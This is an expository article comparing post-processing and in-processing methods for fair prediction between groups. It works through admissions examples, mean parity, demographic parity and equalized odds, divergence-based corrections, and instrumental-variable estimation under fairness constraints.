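# Post-processing and in-processing fairness: correcting a finished estimate compared with estimating under the constraint

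## Fair prediction and the two ways to reach it

Post-processing and in-processing are two methods for making statistical predictions fair between groups of people. Banks, employers and universities use such predictions to judge who will repay a loan, do well in a job or pass a course. A prediction rule learned from past records usually reproduces the differences between groups in those records, whether or not anyone intends it to. Post-processing starts with a rule fitted for accuracy alone and adjusts its output to meet a chosen fairness condition. In-processing builds the condition into the fitting, either by searching only among fair rules or by penalizing unfair ones. A third family of methods, pre-processing, alters the training data before fitting, as *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) explains.

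Both routes can produce a fair rule. They do not always produce the same one, and stating where they part takes some vocabulary.

### An admissions example

*Fairness constraint in Structural Econometrics and Application to fair estimation* (Centorrino, Florens and Loubes, 2022) uses the example of a university that admits students based on a predicted test result. In past data, students from private high schools scored higher than students from public ones. If the prediction uses the type of school, private-school applicants will always have a better chance of admission. The type of school is the *sensitive attribute* in this example, meaning the group variable whose influence on predictions the university wants to limit. It is written S, though some papers write A instead of S. In other applications, the sensitive attribute is sex or ethnicity.

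Let X stand for everything else on the application form (grades, subjects, postcode, family income) and Y for the test result. A *predictor* is a function f that takes X, and possibly S, and returns a prediction of Y. A predicted number or probability is a *score*. A rule such as "admit everyone with a score of 70 or more" turns the score into a yes-or-no *decision*.

A *loss* puts a cost on each error. The usual choice for numbers is the squared error, under which a miss of 10 points costs a hundred times as much as a miss of one point. The *expected loss*, or risk, is the average over the whole population of possible applicants:

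$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f(X,S))^2\big].$$

The predictor with the lowest expected loss is *Bayes-optimal*. For squared loss, it is the conditional mean, $f^*(x,s)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x,S=s]$, which is the average result of all students with the same form and the same type of school. For yes-or-no outcomes, it applies a cutoff to the probability of a yes. If both kinds of error are equally bad, it predicts "yes" whenever that probability exceeds one half, according to the chapter *Classification* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fair machine learning. The *excess risk* of any other predictor $f$ is $R(f)-R(f^*)$.

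A university does not know $f^*$, but it can use the records of $n$ past students to compute the *unconstrained estimate* $\hat f$, the predictor that best fits those records without a fairness constraint.

### Mean parity, demographic parity, equalized odds

*Mean parity* is the weakest of the conditions in this comparison. It requires the same average prediction in every group:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X,S)\mid S=s]=\mathbb{E}[f(X,S)]\quad\text{for every } s.$$

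In the example, private-school and public-school applicants have the same predicted result on average. Centorrino and colleagues call this condition statistical parity, a term that most other authors reserve for the stronger condition below. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017) uses the term "equal means" instead.

*Demographic parity* requires the whole distribution of predictions to be the same. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, define it for numerical predictions by

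$$\mathbb{P}(f(X,S)\le t\mid S=s)=\mathbb{P}(f(X,S)\le t\mid S=s')\quad\text{for all } t,s,s'.$$

The same share of each group then falls below the university's cutoff, wherever it is set. For a yes-or-no decision, the condition only requires equal admission rates.

The difference between these two conditions matters once a cutoff is applied. Suppose both groups have an average score of 62, but public-school scores all lie between 55 and 69 while private-school scores run from 40 to 84. Mean parity holds, but a cutoff of 70 admits only private-school applicants. If the score satisfies demographic parity, the decision does too, provided the cutoff is the same for everyone.

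Researchers still use mean parity largely because it is easy to compute with. It is a linear condition, so the average of two predictors that satisfy it also satisfies it. Demographic parity lacks this property. Suppose one predictor ranks all applicants by grades, and another does the same but reverses the order for private-school applicants. Each can satisfy demographic parity, yet their average gives every private-school applicant much the same middling score and leaves the public-school scores spread out. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, consider full demographic parity too demanding for many numerical predictions and use intermediate conditions that require equality only at a few chosen cutoffs or quantiles.

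*Equalized odds* brings in the true outcome. Let Y = 1 now mean that the student passes the test, and let $\hat Y=1$ mean that the university admits the student. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, require

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat Y=1\mid S=s,Y=y)=\mathbb{P}(\hat Y=1\mid S=s',Y=y)\quad\text{for } y\in\{0,1\}.$$

For y = 1, this equalizes the true positive rate, so among students who would pass, the university admits the same share from each type of school. For y = 0, it equalizes the false positive rate, the share admitted among those who would fail. Requiring equality only for y = 1 gives a weaker condition, *equal opportunity*.

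Hardt and his co-authors proposed equalized odds because they found two faults in demographic parity. First, a university could choose its private-school students carefully and its public-school students at random, and still satisfy demographic parity as long as the two admission rates matched. Second, when pass rates differ between the groups, demographic parity rules out even a perfect forecast, which equalized odds always allows. But equalized odds depends on Y. If private schools drill their pupils for the test, the test result already includes the advantage the university wanted to remove, and equalizing error rates with respect to that result leaves it in place. *Classification* raises this objection in general terms and adds that it applies equally to ordinary prediction without a fairness condition.

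Whichever condition the university picks, the predictors that satisfy it make up the *fair set*, written $\mathcal G$ below.

### With or without the group label

A *group-aware* predictor may use S when it makes a prediction, and a *group-unaware* one may not. *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* (2020) points out that a group-aware predictor can amount to a separate model for each type of school, whereas a group-unaware predictor is one model for all applicants. Many group-unaware methods still need the school type of past students during fitting, because the fairness condition can't be checked without it.

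Leaving S out does not make a predictor fair in any of the senses above. Postcode, subjects and family income together reveal much about the type of school, and a flexible model will use them with much the same effect as using S. Centorrino and colleagues call independence from S "irrelevance in prediction" and treat it as a separate fairness condition. They warn that if private-school families are richer and income raises the score, the university would still discriminate by income.

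Post-processing has traditionally been group-aware, because it adjusts each group's scores differently. This is a drawback where the law forbids using S or the application form doesn't ask for it. *FRAPPÉ* (Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces a form of post-processing that uses only X.

### The two optimization problems

Let $\hat R(f)$ be the average loss over the n past records, and let d be some distance between predictors, such as the mean squared difference between their predictions. The two routes are then

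$$\begin{aligned}\text{correction afterwards:}\quad&\hat f=\arg\min_{f}\hat R(f),\quad\text{then}\quad \hat g_{\text{post}}=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}d(g,\hat f);\\[4pt]\text{constrained estimation:}\quad&\hat g_{\text{in}}=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\hat R(g).\end{aligned}$$

Correction afterwards minimizes the loss over all predictors and then minimizes a distance over the fair ones. Constrained estimation minimizes the loss over the fair ones at once. The test results Y enter $\hat R$ but not d, so in the second step of the correction, closeness to $\hat f$ stands in for accuracy. Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*, describe it as a proxy for the real goal in most post-processing work. (Under equalized odds Y comes back in through the fair set, whose definition involves it.)

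The *projection* of a point onto a set is the member of the set nearest to that point. For example, suppose the university knows only which type of school each applicant attended, so that a predictor consists of two numbers, one for all public-school applicants and one for all private-school applicants. Each predictor is then a point on a graph, with the public-school number on the horizontal axis and the private-school number on the vertical axis. Mean parity holds along the diagonal line where the two numbers are equal.

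Suppose public-school students average 60 on the test and private-school students average 70. The unconstrained estimate is the point (60, 70), which lies above the diagonal, where the two averages are equal. Its projection onto the diagonal, using ordinary Euclidean distance, is (65, 65). But if 80 of every 100 applicants come from public schools, it may make more sense to weight each group's change by the group's size. The nearest point on the diagonal is then (62, 62), so the distance must be specified before "nearest" has a meaning.

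Constrained estimation searches along the diagonal without first computing the point (60, 70), and stops where the expected loss is lowest, at the overall average of 62. So in this example the two routes agree under one choice of distance but not under the other. The next section gives the general rule. In real problems the point is a whole function and the fair set has many dimensions. That set is flat, like the diagonal, under mean parity but not under demographic parity.

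Full fairness can cost a lot of accuracy, and many methods settle for less. They replace the fair set by a penalty $U(g)$ that measures how far g breaks the condition, with a weight λ that the user chooses:

$$\min_g\; d(g,\hat f)+\lambda\,U(g)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\min_g\;\hat R(g)+\lambda\,U(g).$$

The penalized in-processing and post-processing problems both give the unconstrained estimate when the penalty weight λ is 0, and their solutions move towards the fair set as λ grows. Ţifrea and colleagues compare the two problems in this way to turn existing in-processing methods into post-processing ones.

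### Three things that go by the name of post-processing

The second step of the correction, as written above, changes a function, so the adjustment for a given applicant may depend on everything on the form. The projections of Centorrino and colleagues work this way, as does the correction in *FRAPPÉ*, which adds to the old prediction a term that depends on all of X.

Much of the literature uses "post-processing" more narrowly, to mean a transformation of scores in which the new prediction may depend only on the old score and the group, with added randomness if necessary. Hardt and colleagues call the result a derived predictor. Setting a different cutoff for each type of school is the simplest example.

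Flipping finished labels is narrower still. The method takes each applicant's yes-or-no label and group, and changes some of the labels. With two groups, four numbers describe any such rule completely, namely the probability of a final "yes" for each combination of old label and group. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) divides the post-processing algorithms it covers into those that learn which labels to change from a probability distribution and those that flip labels at random.

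The information available to a correction limits how good it can be. Suppose a university has rejected two public-school applicants, with scores of 69 and 31, and fairness calls for one more public-school admission. A transformation of scores can pick the applicant with 69. A rule that receives only the labels cannot distinguish the two and has to choose at random. A correction of the function could also take into account, for example, that the applicant with 69 took harder subjects. A theorem about one of these operations therefore has little bearing on the others, and a poor result for label flipping is not evidence against projection.

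The published classifications do not help much here. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort et al., 2022) sorts 56 publications on post-processing by whether they correct the inputs, the classifier or the outputs. It puts the method of Hardt, Price and Srebro under classifier correction, although that method does not change the inside of the classifier, and it puts most group-specific cutoffs under output correction. Classifier correction also includes methods that relabel the leaves of a finished decision tree. The post-processing techniques listed in *CAFP* (2026) include one that changes how training examples are sampled. Some methods fit more than one category. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which evaluates corrections for vendor-controlled systems that flag students for extra help, includes one that flips labels but uses the underlying probabilities to choose which ones.

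### What it means for one route to be better

Researchers often claim that one route is generally better. Ferrara (2026) writes in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that in-processing typically reaches the best trade-off between usefulness and fairness, and that changing outputs afterwards often harms the quality of the model. Hardt and colleagues, however, proved that correcting a Bayes-optimal score gives the best predictor that satisfies equalized odds, so in-processing cannot improve on it. Such claims can all be true, because "better" may refer to different quantities.

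The two routes can be compared in the limit of unlimited data. The *price of fairness* is the accuracy lost in this limit by requiring a fair predictor, $\min_{g\in\mathcal G}R(g)-R(f^*)$. In the graph-paper example it is 16 squared points, the excess risk of predicting 62 for everyone, while the ruler's projection to 65 has an excess risk of 25. If both routes choose from the same predictors, correction afterwards can at best match the expected loss of constrained estimation, which minimizes that loss over the fair set.

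With a few hundred records, the ordering no longer follows from the definitions. Both routes then have to estimate accuracy and the fairness condition, and they may use different data to do so. For demographic parity, for example, Chzhen and colleagues carry out the correction using data on people with no recorded outcomes. A university could use every past application form for that step, including those from applicants who never took the test.

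"Better" may also refer to *distortion*, which is how far, and for whom, the fair predictions depart from the unconstrained ones. Correcting afterwards has the advantage here by construction, at least in the distance it minimizes. Di Gennaro and colleagues treat the number of changed decisions as a separate target, and cite earlier evidence that some methods change far more decisions than others at similar accuracy and fairness. Averages can hide how unevenly the changes fall across groups. Moving everyone to 65 raises each public-school prediction by 5 points and lowers each private-school prediction by 5. Moving everyone to 62 is more accurate, but it raises public-school predictions by only 2 points and lowers private-school predictions by 8.

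## When correcting afterwards gives the same answer as fitting under the constraint

In the admissions example, the two routes met at 62 when the distance counted each group by its size, and parted when it counted the groups equally. An identity for squared loss explains this. For any predictor g,

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-g)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(Y-f^*)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(f^*-g)^2],$$

where $f^*$ is the conditional expectation of Y given X and S.

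To prove this, we write the error $Y-g$ as $(Y-f^*)+(f^*-g)$, square it and take the expectation. This gives the two terms on the right plus a cross term, $2\,\mathbb{E}[(Y-f^*)(f^*-g)]$. Among applicants with the same form and the same type of school, $f^*-g$ is a fixed number, and $Y-f^*$ averages to zero because $f^*$ is their average result. The cross term is therefore zero.

The term $\mathbb{E}[(Y-f^*)^2]$ does not depend on g. Minimizing expected loss over whichever fair set $\mathcal G$ the university has chosen is therefore the same problem as projecting $f^*$ onto $\mathcal G$, which means finding the member closest to $f^*$ in mean squared difference. The fairness constraint raises the minimum expected loss by the squared distance from $f^*$ to $\mathcal G$. The proof does not use the shape of the fair set, so the result holds for demographic parity as well as for mean parity.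 Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, derive the identity from Pythagoras' theorem and point out that it is the only step in their theory that needs squared loss.

The average in $\mathbb{E}[(f^*-g)^2]$ runs over applicants, so the matching distance weights each group by its size.

The identity also covers yes-or-no decisions. If $Y$ and $g$ are both 0 or 1, $(Y-g)^2$ equals 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so the expected loss is the error rate. Here $f^*$ is the probability that $Y=1$. The most accurate fair decision rule is therefore the fair rule closest to these probabilities, which may differ from the fair rule closest to the decisions obtained by thresholding them at one half.

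### A worked example under mean parity

Take two groups of equal size whose average predicted probabilities of passing the test are 0.4 and 0.7. Mean parity requires a common average m. The cheapest way to move a group's average by a given amount is to move everyone in the group by that amount, because uneven changes with the same average have a larger mean square. The correction therefore minimizes

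$$\tfrac12(m-0.4)^2+\tfrac12(0.7-m)^2,$$

which is lowest at m = 0.55. Everyone in the lower-scoring group gains 0.15, everyone in the higher-scoring group loses 0.15, and the expected squared error rises by $0.15^2=0.0225$.

Constrained estimation gives the same result without using a distance. In the simplest case, the university knows only the type of school, so a fair predictor is one number for all applicants. The best number is the overall pass rate, 0.55, with a squared error of 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Without the constraint, the error is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in one group and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in the other, or 0.225 on average. The difference is again 0.0225.

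The two approaches also agree when fairness is only partial. In *Mean Parity Fair Regression in RKHS*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2023) prove that the most accurate predictor that keeps a fraction α of each group's original deviation from the overall average is a weighted average, with weight α on the unconstrained predictor and 1 − α on the best fair one. The loss rises by $(1-\alpha)^2$ times the increase under full fairness. In the example, halving the gap from 0.3 to 0.15 therefore raises the loss by about 0.0056, a quarter of the increase from closing it.

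### Linear models and finite samples

Many users fit a linear model, which predicts $b^\top z$, where z lists the applicant's characteristics and a constant. The identity still holds when the best linear predictor $f_L$ replaces $f^*$ and g is also linear, even if the true relationship is curved. Least squares makes the error $Y-f_L$ orthogonal to every variable in z, meaning that the product of the error and each variable averages to zero. The error is therefore also orthogonal to any linear combination of those variables, including $f_L-g$, so the cross term is again zero.

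The argument also works on a sample. For the least-squares fit $\hat f$ and any linear g,

$$\frac1n\sum_i (y_i-g_i)^2=\frac1n\sum_i (y_i-\hat f_i)^2+\frac1n\sum_i(\hat f_i-g_i)^2,$$

where $g_i$ and $\hat f_i$ are the predictions for record i. This is exact for any number of records. With 50 students or 50 million, correcting the least-squares fit gives the same predictions as fitting under the constraint, as long as the correction measures distance at the data points and both routes estimate the fairness condition in the same way.

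The distance looks less natural when it is written in terms of the coefficients. It is $(b-\hat b)^\top A\,(b-\hat b)$, where A is the average of $zz^\top$ over the records. Centorrino and colleagues derive the constrained coefficients of a linear model from the unconstrained ones. If the fairness condition is $Fb=0$, their formula becomes, for ordinary regression,

$$\hat b_{\text{in}}=\hat b-A^{-1}F^\top(FA^{-1}F^\top)^{-1}F\hat b.$$

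The right-hand side depends on the test results only through $\hat b$, so a university that has kept its fitted coefficients and the applicants' characteristics can compute the constrained estimate without the results. Replacing A by the identity matrix gives the fair coefficients nearest to $\hat b$ in Euclidean distance. These coefficients usually predict less accurately, and their predictions change if someone records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars.

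The same difficulty arises in more flexible models. Wei and colleagues work in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions whose measure of length typically depends on how rough a function is. Under mean parity, the fair functions form a subspace, and projecting the least-squares fit onto it using the space's own distance gives a predictor that is fair but not optimal. They use this predictor only to get an upper bound on how much the fairness constraint increases prediction error. The bound is the mean square of the part that the projection removes. To find the optimum, they have to include the prediction error in the calculation as well.

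### Excess risk as the distance

For a loss other than squared error, the matching distance is the excess risk, $d(g,f^*)=R(g)-R(f^*)$. Since $R(f^*)$ is constant, the fair predictor with the smallest excess risk also has the smallest expected loss.

This would be of little use if measuring the distance required the outcomes. For *proper* losses it does not. A loss is proper if reporting the true probability minimizes its expected value. According to *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009), the excess risk of a proper loss is the average of a *Bregman divergence* between the true probability p and the reported probability q. Such a divergence is the gap at p between a convex function φ and its tangent drawn at q:

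$$B_\phi(p,q)=\phi(p)-\phi(q)-(p-q)\,\phi'(q).$$

The choice $\phi(p)=p^2$ gives $(p-q)^2$, the distance for squared loss. Log loss, the usual loss for training probability models, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Its excess risk is the average *Kullback-Leibler divergence*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) lists the corresponding formula for outcomes with more than two categories.

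A least-squares correction of a model that users judge by log loss therefore solves a different problem. Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon (2019), in *Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification*, solve the matching one for conditions that are linear in average scores, including mean parity. They show that an original score r becomes

$$r'=\frac{1+\mu-\sqrt{(1+\mu)^2-4r\mu}}{2\mu}.$$

Under mean parity with a group-aware predictor, μ is one number per group. A positive μ lowers the group's scores, a negative μ raises them, and μ = 0 leaves them unchanged. The order of applicants within a group stays the same. Rearranging the formula gives $r'-r=-\mu\,r'(1-r')$, so the change shrinks as the new score approaches 0 or 1.

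The difference can be large for individuals. Suppose every applicant in the two equal groups has a score of either 0.1 or 0.9. In the lower-scoring group, five in eight applicants have 0.1, so the average is 0.4. In the higher-scoring group, one in four does, so the average is 0.7. Three corrections that each satisfy mean parity give the following scores.

| Group | Original score | Least squares | Log loss | Reversed Kullback-Leibler |
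|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-scoring | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Lower-scoring | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Higher-scoring | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Higher-scoring | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Least squares moves every applicant's estimate by 0.15, which pushes one above 1 and another below 0. Clipping those two to 1 and 0 would break mean parity, since the group averages would become 0.53 and 0.56. The log-loss correction moves some estimates by 0.20 and others by 0.05. It raises the squared error by 0.027, compared with 0.0225 for least squares, so each correction is best only under the loss it minimizes.

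The last column comes from swapping the arguments of the divergence, which is not symmetric. Log loss corresponds to putting the original score first, which is how Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon justify their order. Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Adult and COMPAS*, allow both orders. They treat correction as a projection under any of a family of divergences and multiply each class probability by a factor that depends on the fairness condition. In this example, the reversed order adds a constant to the log-odds of everyone in one group and subtracts it in the other. This raises the expected log loss by 0.088, slightly more than the 0.083 for the order that matches log loss, so the reversed correction isn't the constrained optimum.

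### A version of equalized odds with no penalty for correcting

Equalized odds is harder to handle than mean parity because its definition involves the outcome. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, show that learning a nearly optimal linear rule under equalized odds can take exponential time in the worst case, under a standard assumption about computational hardness. They therefore propose a weaker condition, *equalized correlations*, which uses only variances and covariances. A score R satisfies it if

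$$\sigma_{RS}\,\sigma_Y^2=\sigma_{RY}\,\sigma_{YS},$$

where $\sigma_{RS}$ is the covariance of R and S, and $\sigma_Y^2$ is the variance of Y. In words, the score may be correlated with the type of school only as far as their linear relationships with the test result account for it. Equalized odds generally implies this condition but not the other way round. For linear predictors the two are equivalent if X, S and Y are jointly Gaussian.

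Their Theorem 5 concerns the best linear predictor under this condition and squared loss. Let $\hat R$ be the best linear predictor without the condition, and let all variables have mean zero. Then the best fair linear predictor is

$$R^\star=\hat R-\alpha\left(S-\hat R\,\frac{\sigma_{YS}}{\sigma_Y^2}\right),\qquad
\alpha=\frac{\sigma_{YS}-\sigma_{\hat RY}\,\sigma_{YS}/\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_S^2-2\sigma_{YS}^2/\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_{\hat RY}\,\sigma_{YS}^2/\sigma_Y^4}.$$

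The correction needs each applicant's old score and group, plus four variances and covariances, but it does not need X. The theorem does not assume Gaussian data.

This works because of the linear version of the squared-loss identity. Any linear predictor R has the same covariance with Y as with $\hat R$, because the remaining error $Y-\hat R$ is uncorrelated with every linear predictor. The fairness condition therefore requires R to be uncorrelated with $v=S-\hat R\,\sigma_{YS}/\sigma_Y^2$, which is also a linear predictor. The predictors that satisfy this condition form a linear subspace, and projecting $\hat R$ onto it means subtracting $\alpha v$ from $\hat R$.

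In one example, half of all students pass (Y = 1) and half fail (Y = −1). The type of school S, also coded 1 or −1, matches the result for 90% of students. An entrance exam X matches it for 80%, and its errors are independent of the type of school. The best linear predictor is roughly 0.28X + 0.67S, which relies mainly on the type of school. Here α is about 1.42, and the formula returns 0.6X. This removes the type of school completely, even though the correction does not use the exam result separately. The squared error rises from 0.30 to 0.64, the lowest possible for a linear predictor that satisfies the condition.

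### The constrained optimum as a formula

Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models*, start from the constrained problem and end with a correction. They consider, among others, fairness conditions of the form $\mathbb{E}[\kappa(X,S)\,g(X,S)]=0$, where κ is a weight that may be negative. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns the constrained problem into minimizing $R(g)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa g]$ for a suitable number λ. For squared loss, setting the derivative to zero at each value of X and S gives $2(g-f^*)+\lambda\kappa=0$. The fairness condition then determines λ, and the solution is

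$$g^*=f^*-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\kappa,\qquad \lambda=\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa f^*]}{\mathbb{E}[\kappa^2]}.$$

For mean parity between two groups, κ is one divided by the group's share of the population, with a minus sign for one of the groups. If the groups are equal in size, κ is 2 or −2. In the example with averages of 0.4 and 0.7, $\mathbb{E}[\kappa f^*]$ is 0.3 and $\mathbb{E}[\kappa^2]$ is 4, so λ is 0.15 and everyone's estimate moves by 0.15. In the admissions example, κ is 5 for private schools and −1.25 for public ones, and the formula again gives 62 for everyone.

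Other conditions produce uneven shifts. One that Nabi and her co-authors treat sets the average causal effect of S on the prediction to zero. The size of the shift is inversely proportional to the probability of the applicant's group given the rest of the form, so the prediction for a private-school applicant with a form typical of public schools shifts more than the predictions for other private-school applicants. For log loss, the solution satisfies a quadratic equation. Under mean parity, this is the equation that gives the formula for r′ above.

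These formulas suggest estimating $f^*$ and the other unknown quantities, such as group probabilities, with any standard software and then inserting the estimates. This procedure has the form of post-processing but targets the in-processing optimum. Nabi and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets at each of several sizes from 100 to 1,600 records. Under the causal condition with squared loss, the risk approached the constrained optimum as the samples grew. When they deliberately used wrong models for the auxiliary quantities, the predictions stayed close to fair but no longer reached the optimal risk.

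They also ran the method on data about the COMPAS risk tool, which US courts use in decisions on pre-trial release. The task was to predict reoffending within two years without a direct effect of race. Their corrected models ranked defendants more accurately than a model fitted by constrained maximum likelihood. They report a remaining direct effect of zero on the test data, compared with 0.0013 for the constrained fit and 0.044 with no constraint. This comparison covers one dataset and one in-processing method, so it is weak evidence about the two approaches in general.

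*fairret* (2023) makes a post-processing step part of in-processing by computing the distance from a model's current scores to their fair projection and adding it to the training loss as a penalty. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) builds one algorithm of each type, all aimed at the same optimal fair classifier. The in-processing algorithm weights errors differently by group during training, while the post-processing algorithm inserts estimates into the formula for the optimal classifier.

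### Four premises

Agreement between the two routes rests on four premises.

1. The distance matches the loss. Squared loss needs the mean squared difference in predictions, and log loss needs the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the original score first. The match breaks down if, for example, the outcome is informative about the predictor only through instruments, as in the econometric models of Centorrino and colleagues.

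2. The correction starts from the full score. For yes-or-no outcomes, the result of Hardt and colleagues on correcting Bayes-optimal scores covers not only equalized odds but any loss and any fairness condition that depends only on predictions, groups and outcomes. Their proof gives each applicant the decision that the best fair rule would make for a randomly drawn applicant with the same score and group. Since those two applicants are equally likely to pass, neither the expected loss nor the fairness of the rule changes. Finished labels may not be enough. In the example with the entrance exam, the sign of 0.28X + 0.67S is always the sign of S, so a yes-or-no label would have lost the exam result.

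3. The model class is unrestricted or linear. The cross term vanishes because the difference between two predictors in the class is itself a direction in which the fit could have moved. A cap on the size of the coefficients or on the number of variables removes this property, and Woodworth and colleagues give examples in which correction then does no better than chance.

4. The correction sees all the information that the optimum needs. If it may not use the group label, for instance, the best correction can depend on how likely each group is given the rest of the form, which the score alone does not reveal. High accuracy before the correction is no guarantee either. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) constructs two sources of information that allow equally accurate predictions without a fairness condition but not with one.

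## Why the answers differ when the outcome is seen through instruments

The two routes can give different answers even with squared loss, unlimited data and a linear fairness condition. This happens when the analyst wants to know how people's characteristics affect the outcome, rather than the average outcome of people with those characteristics, and can only observe that effect indirectly. Economists meet this problem whenever people choose their own characteristics, as families choose schools. Centorrino and colleagues work out the consequences for fair estimation in a preprint that became the book chapter *Fairness in Machine Learning and Econometrics* (Centorrino, Florens and Loubes, 2022). Four statements in the preprint need correcting: those about a linear example, the condition for the two routes to agree, a smoothness assumption and the symbol for noise.

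### Instrumental variables

In the admissions example, private-school students average 70 on the test and public-school students 60. Part of this gap may come from the families. Parents who pay for a private school may also help more with homework, which the application form does not record. Let

$$Y=\varphi(X,S)+\varepsilon,$$

where φ is the effect of the recorded characteristics and ε is everything else, including help with homework. Then ε is higher on average among private-school students. Economists call such a dependence between characteristics and error *endogeneity*. Della Vecchia and Basu (2023), in *Stochastic Online Instrumental Variable Regression*, list omitted variables, strategic behaviour and measurement errors among its causes. Under endogeneity φ is not the conditional mean $f^*$, so a model that predicts test results perfectly well can still be wrong about φ.

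An *instrumental variable*, or instrument, is a variable W that affects the characteristics but is unrelated to the error. Suppose a lottery hands out vouchers for private schools. Winning makes a family more likely to choose a private school, but because the draw is random, it has nothing to do with how much the parents help. Among the losers, 20% attend a private school and the average result is 62. Among the winners, 50% do and the average is 63.5. If school type is the only recorded characteristic, φ consists of two numbers, which must satisfy

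$$0.8\,\varphi_{\text{public}}+0.2\,\varphi_{\text{private}}=62,\qquad 0.5\,\varphi_{\text{public}}+0.5\,\varphi_{\text{private}}=63.5.$$

The solution is 61 for public schools and 66 for private ones, so the school itself accounts for 5 points of the 10-point gap. The rest reflects which families choose private schools.

*Debiasing Machine Learning Models by Using Weakly Supervised Learning* (Brotto, Loubes and colleagues, 2024) gives the two conditions that instruments must meet. First, the error must average zero at every value of the instrument. Second, the instrument must be informative enough that only the zero function averages zero at every value of it. This ensures that the equations have at most one solution. A lottery that did not change anyone's choice of school would violate the second condition, because the two equations above would then have the same left-hand side.

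### An equation that magnifies errors

With more characteristics and more values of the instrument, there is one equation for every value w:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid W=w]=\mathbb{E}[\varphi(X,S)\mid W=w].$$

The left-hand side is a function of w, written r, that the analyst can estimate from records. The right-hand side applies an operation K, which replaces φ with its average among people with the same value of the instrument. The system is then $K\varphi=r$. Recovering φ from r means undoing K, so it is an *inverse problem*.

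Undoing an average magnifies any error in it. If the winners' average in the voucher example were off by 0.3 points, the estimated effect of private school would be off by 0.3/(0.5 − 0.2), or one point. If the vouchers had raised private-school attendance only from 20% to 21%, the same 0.3-point error would put the estimate off by 30 points.

When characteristics and instruments are continuous, this magnification usually has no limit. Suppose φ rises and falls many times as family income increases. Averaging over everyone with the same value of the instrument flattens these waves. Faster waves are flattened more, so less of them remains in r, and a tiny error in r can correspond to a large wave in φ. *Convergent regularization in inverse problems and linear plug-and-play denoisers* (2023) gives Hadamard's standard definition, under which a problem is *ill-posed* if a solution may not exist,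 be unique or be stable under small changes in the data. *Debiased Ill-Posed Regression* (2025) describes this instability as a well-known difficulty with equations of this type.

The usual remedy is to penalize large solutions. Centorrino and colleagues use *Tikhonov regularization*, which replaces the equation by

$$\hat\varphi_\alpha=\arg\min_{\varphi}\;\|\hat r-K\varphi\|^2+\alpha\|\varphi\|^2=(\alpha I+K^*K)^{-1}K^*\hat r.$$

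Here $\hat r$ is the estimate of $r$, $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the mean square of a function, the operation $I$ leaves a function unchanged, and $\alpha$ is a small positive number. The operation $K^*$ works in the opposite direction to $K$, averaging a function of the instrument among people with the same characteristics.

When K shrinks a pattern in φ to a fraction σ of its size, solving the equation directly divides by σ, so for σ = 0.01 it magnifies any error in that pattern 100 times. With the penalty, Tikhonov regularization instead multiplies the error by $\sigma/(\sigma^2+\alpha)$, which is about 1 for α = 0.01. However, it keeps only a share $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\alpha)$ of the pattern itself. With the same α, that share is 99% for σ = 0.9 but only 1% for σ = 0.01.

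### Two fair targets

Centorrino and colleagues write fairness as a linear equation, $F\varphi=0$. Under mean parity, F computes how far each group's average prediction is from the overall average. Under their other condition, irrelevance in prediction, F extracts the part of φ that depends on S. With two types of school, any φ has the form $\varphi_0(X)+\varphi_1(X)S$, and irrelevance requires $\varphi_1$ to be zero. Full demographic parity isn't linear, so it doesn't fit this form, and they leave it to later work.

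The functions with $F\varphi=0$ form a flat set, and P denotes projection onto it in the ordinary mean squared distance. The two routes are then

$$\hat\varphi_{\text{post}}=P\hat\varphi_\alpha,\qquad
\hat\varphi_{\text{in}}=\arg\min_{F\varphi=0}\;\|\hat r-K\varphi\|^2+\alpha\|\varphi\|^2 .$$

The constrained route amounts to using KP in place of K. As the data grow and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the two estimates approach

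$$P\varphi=\arg\min_{Fg=0}\|\varphi-g\|^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\varphi_K=\arg\min_{Fg=0}\|K(\varphi-g)\|^2 .$$

Both limits are fair functions nearest to φ, but they are nearest under different distances. The second distance can be written as the inner product of $\varphi-g$ and $K^*K(\varphi-g)$, so $K^*K$ determines how much each kind of departure from φ counts. In ordinary regression, the characteristics serve as their own instruments, K leaves functions unchanged, and the two distances are equal. The squared-loss identity covers this case. When the instruments are distinct from the characteristics, $K^*K$ gives little weight to departures that K shrinks nearly to zero, so constrained estimation may move far from φ in those directions with little effect on the fit.

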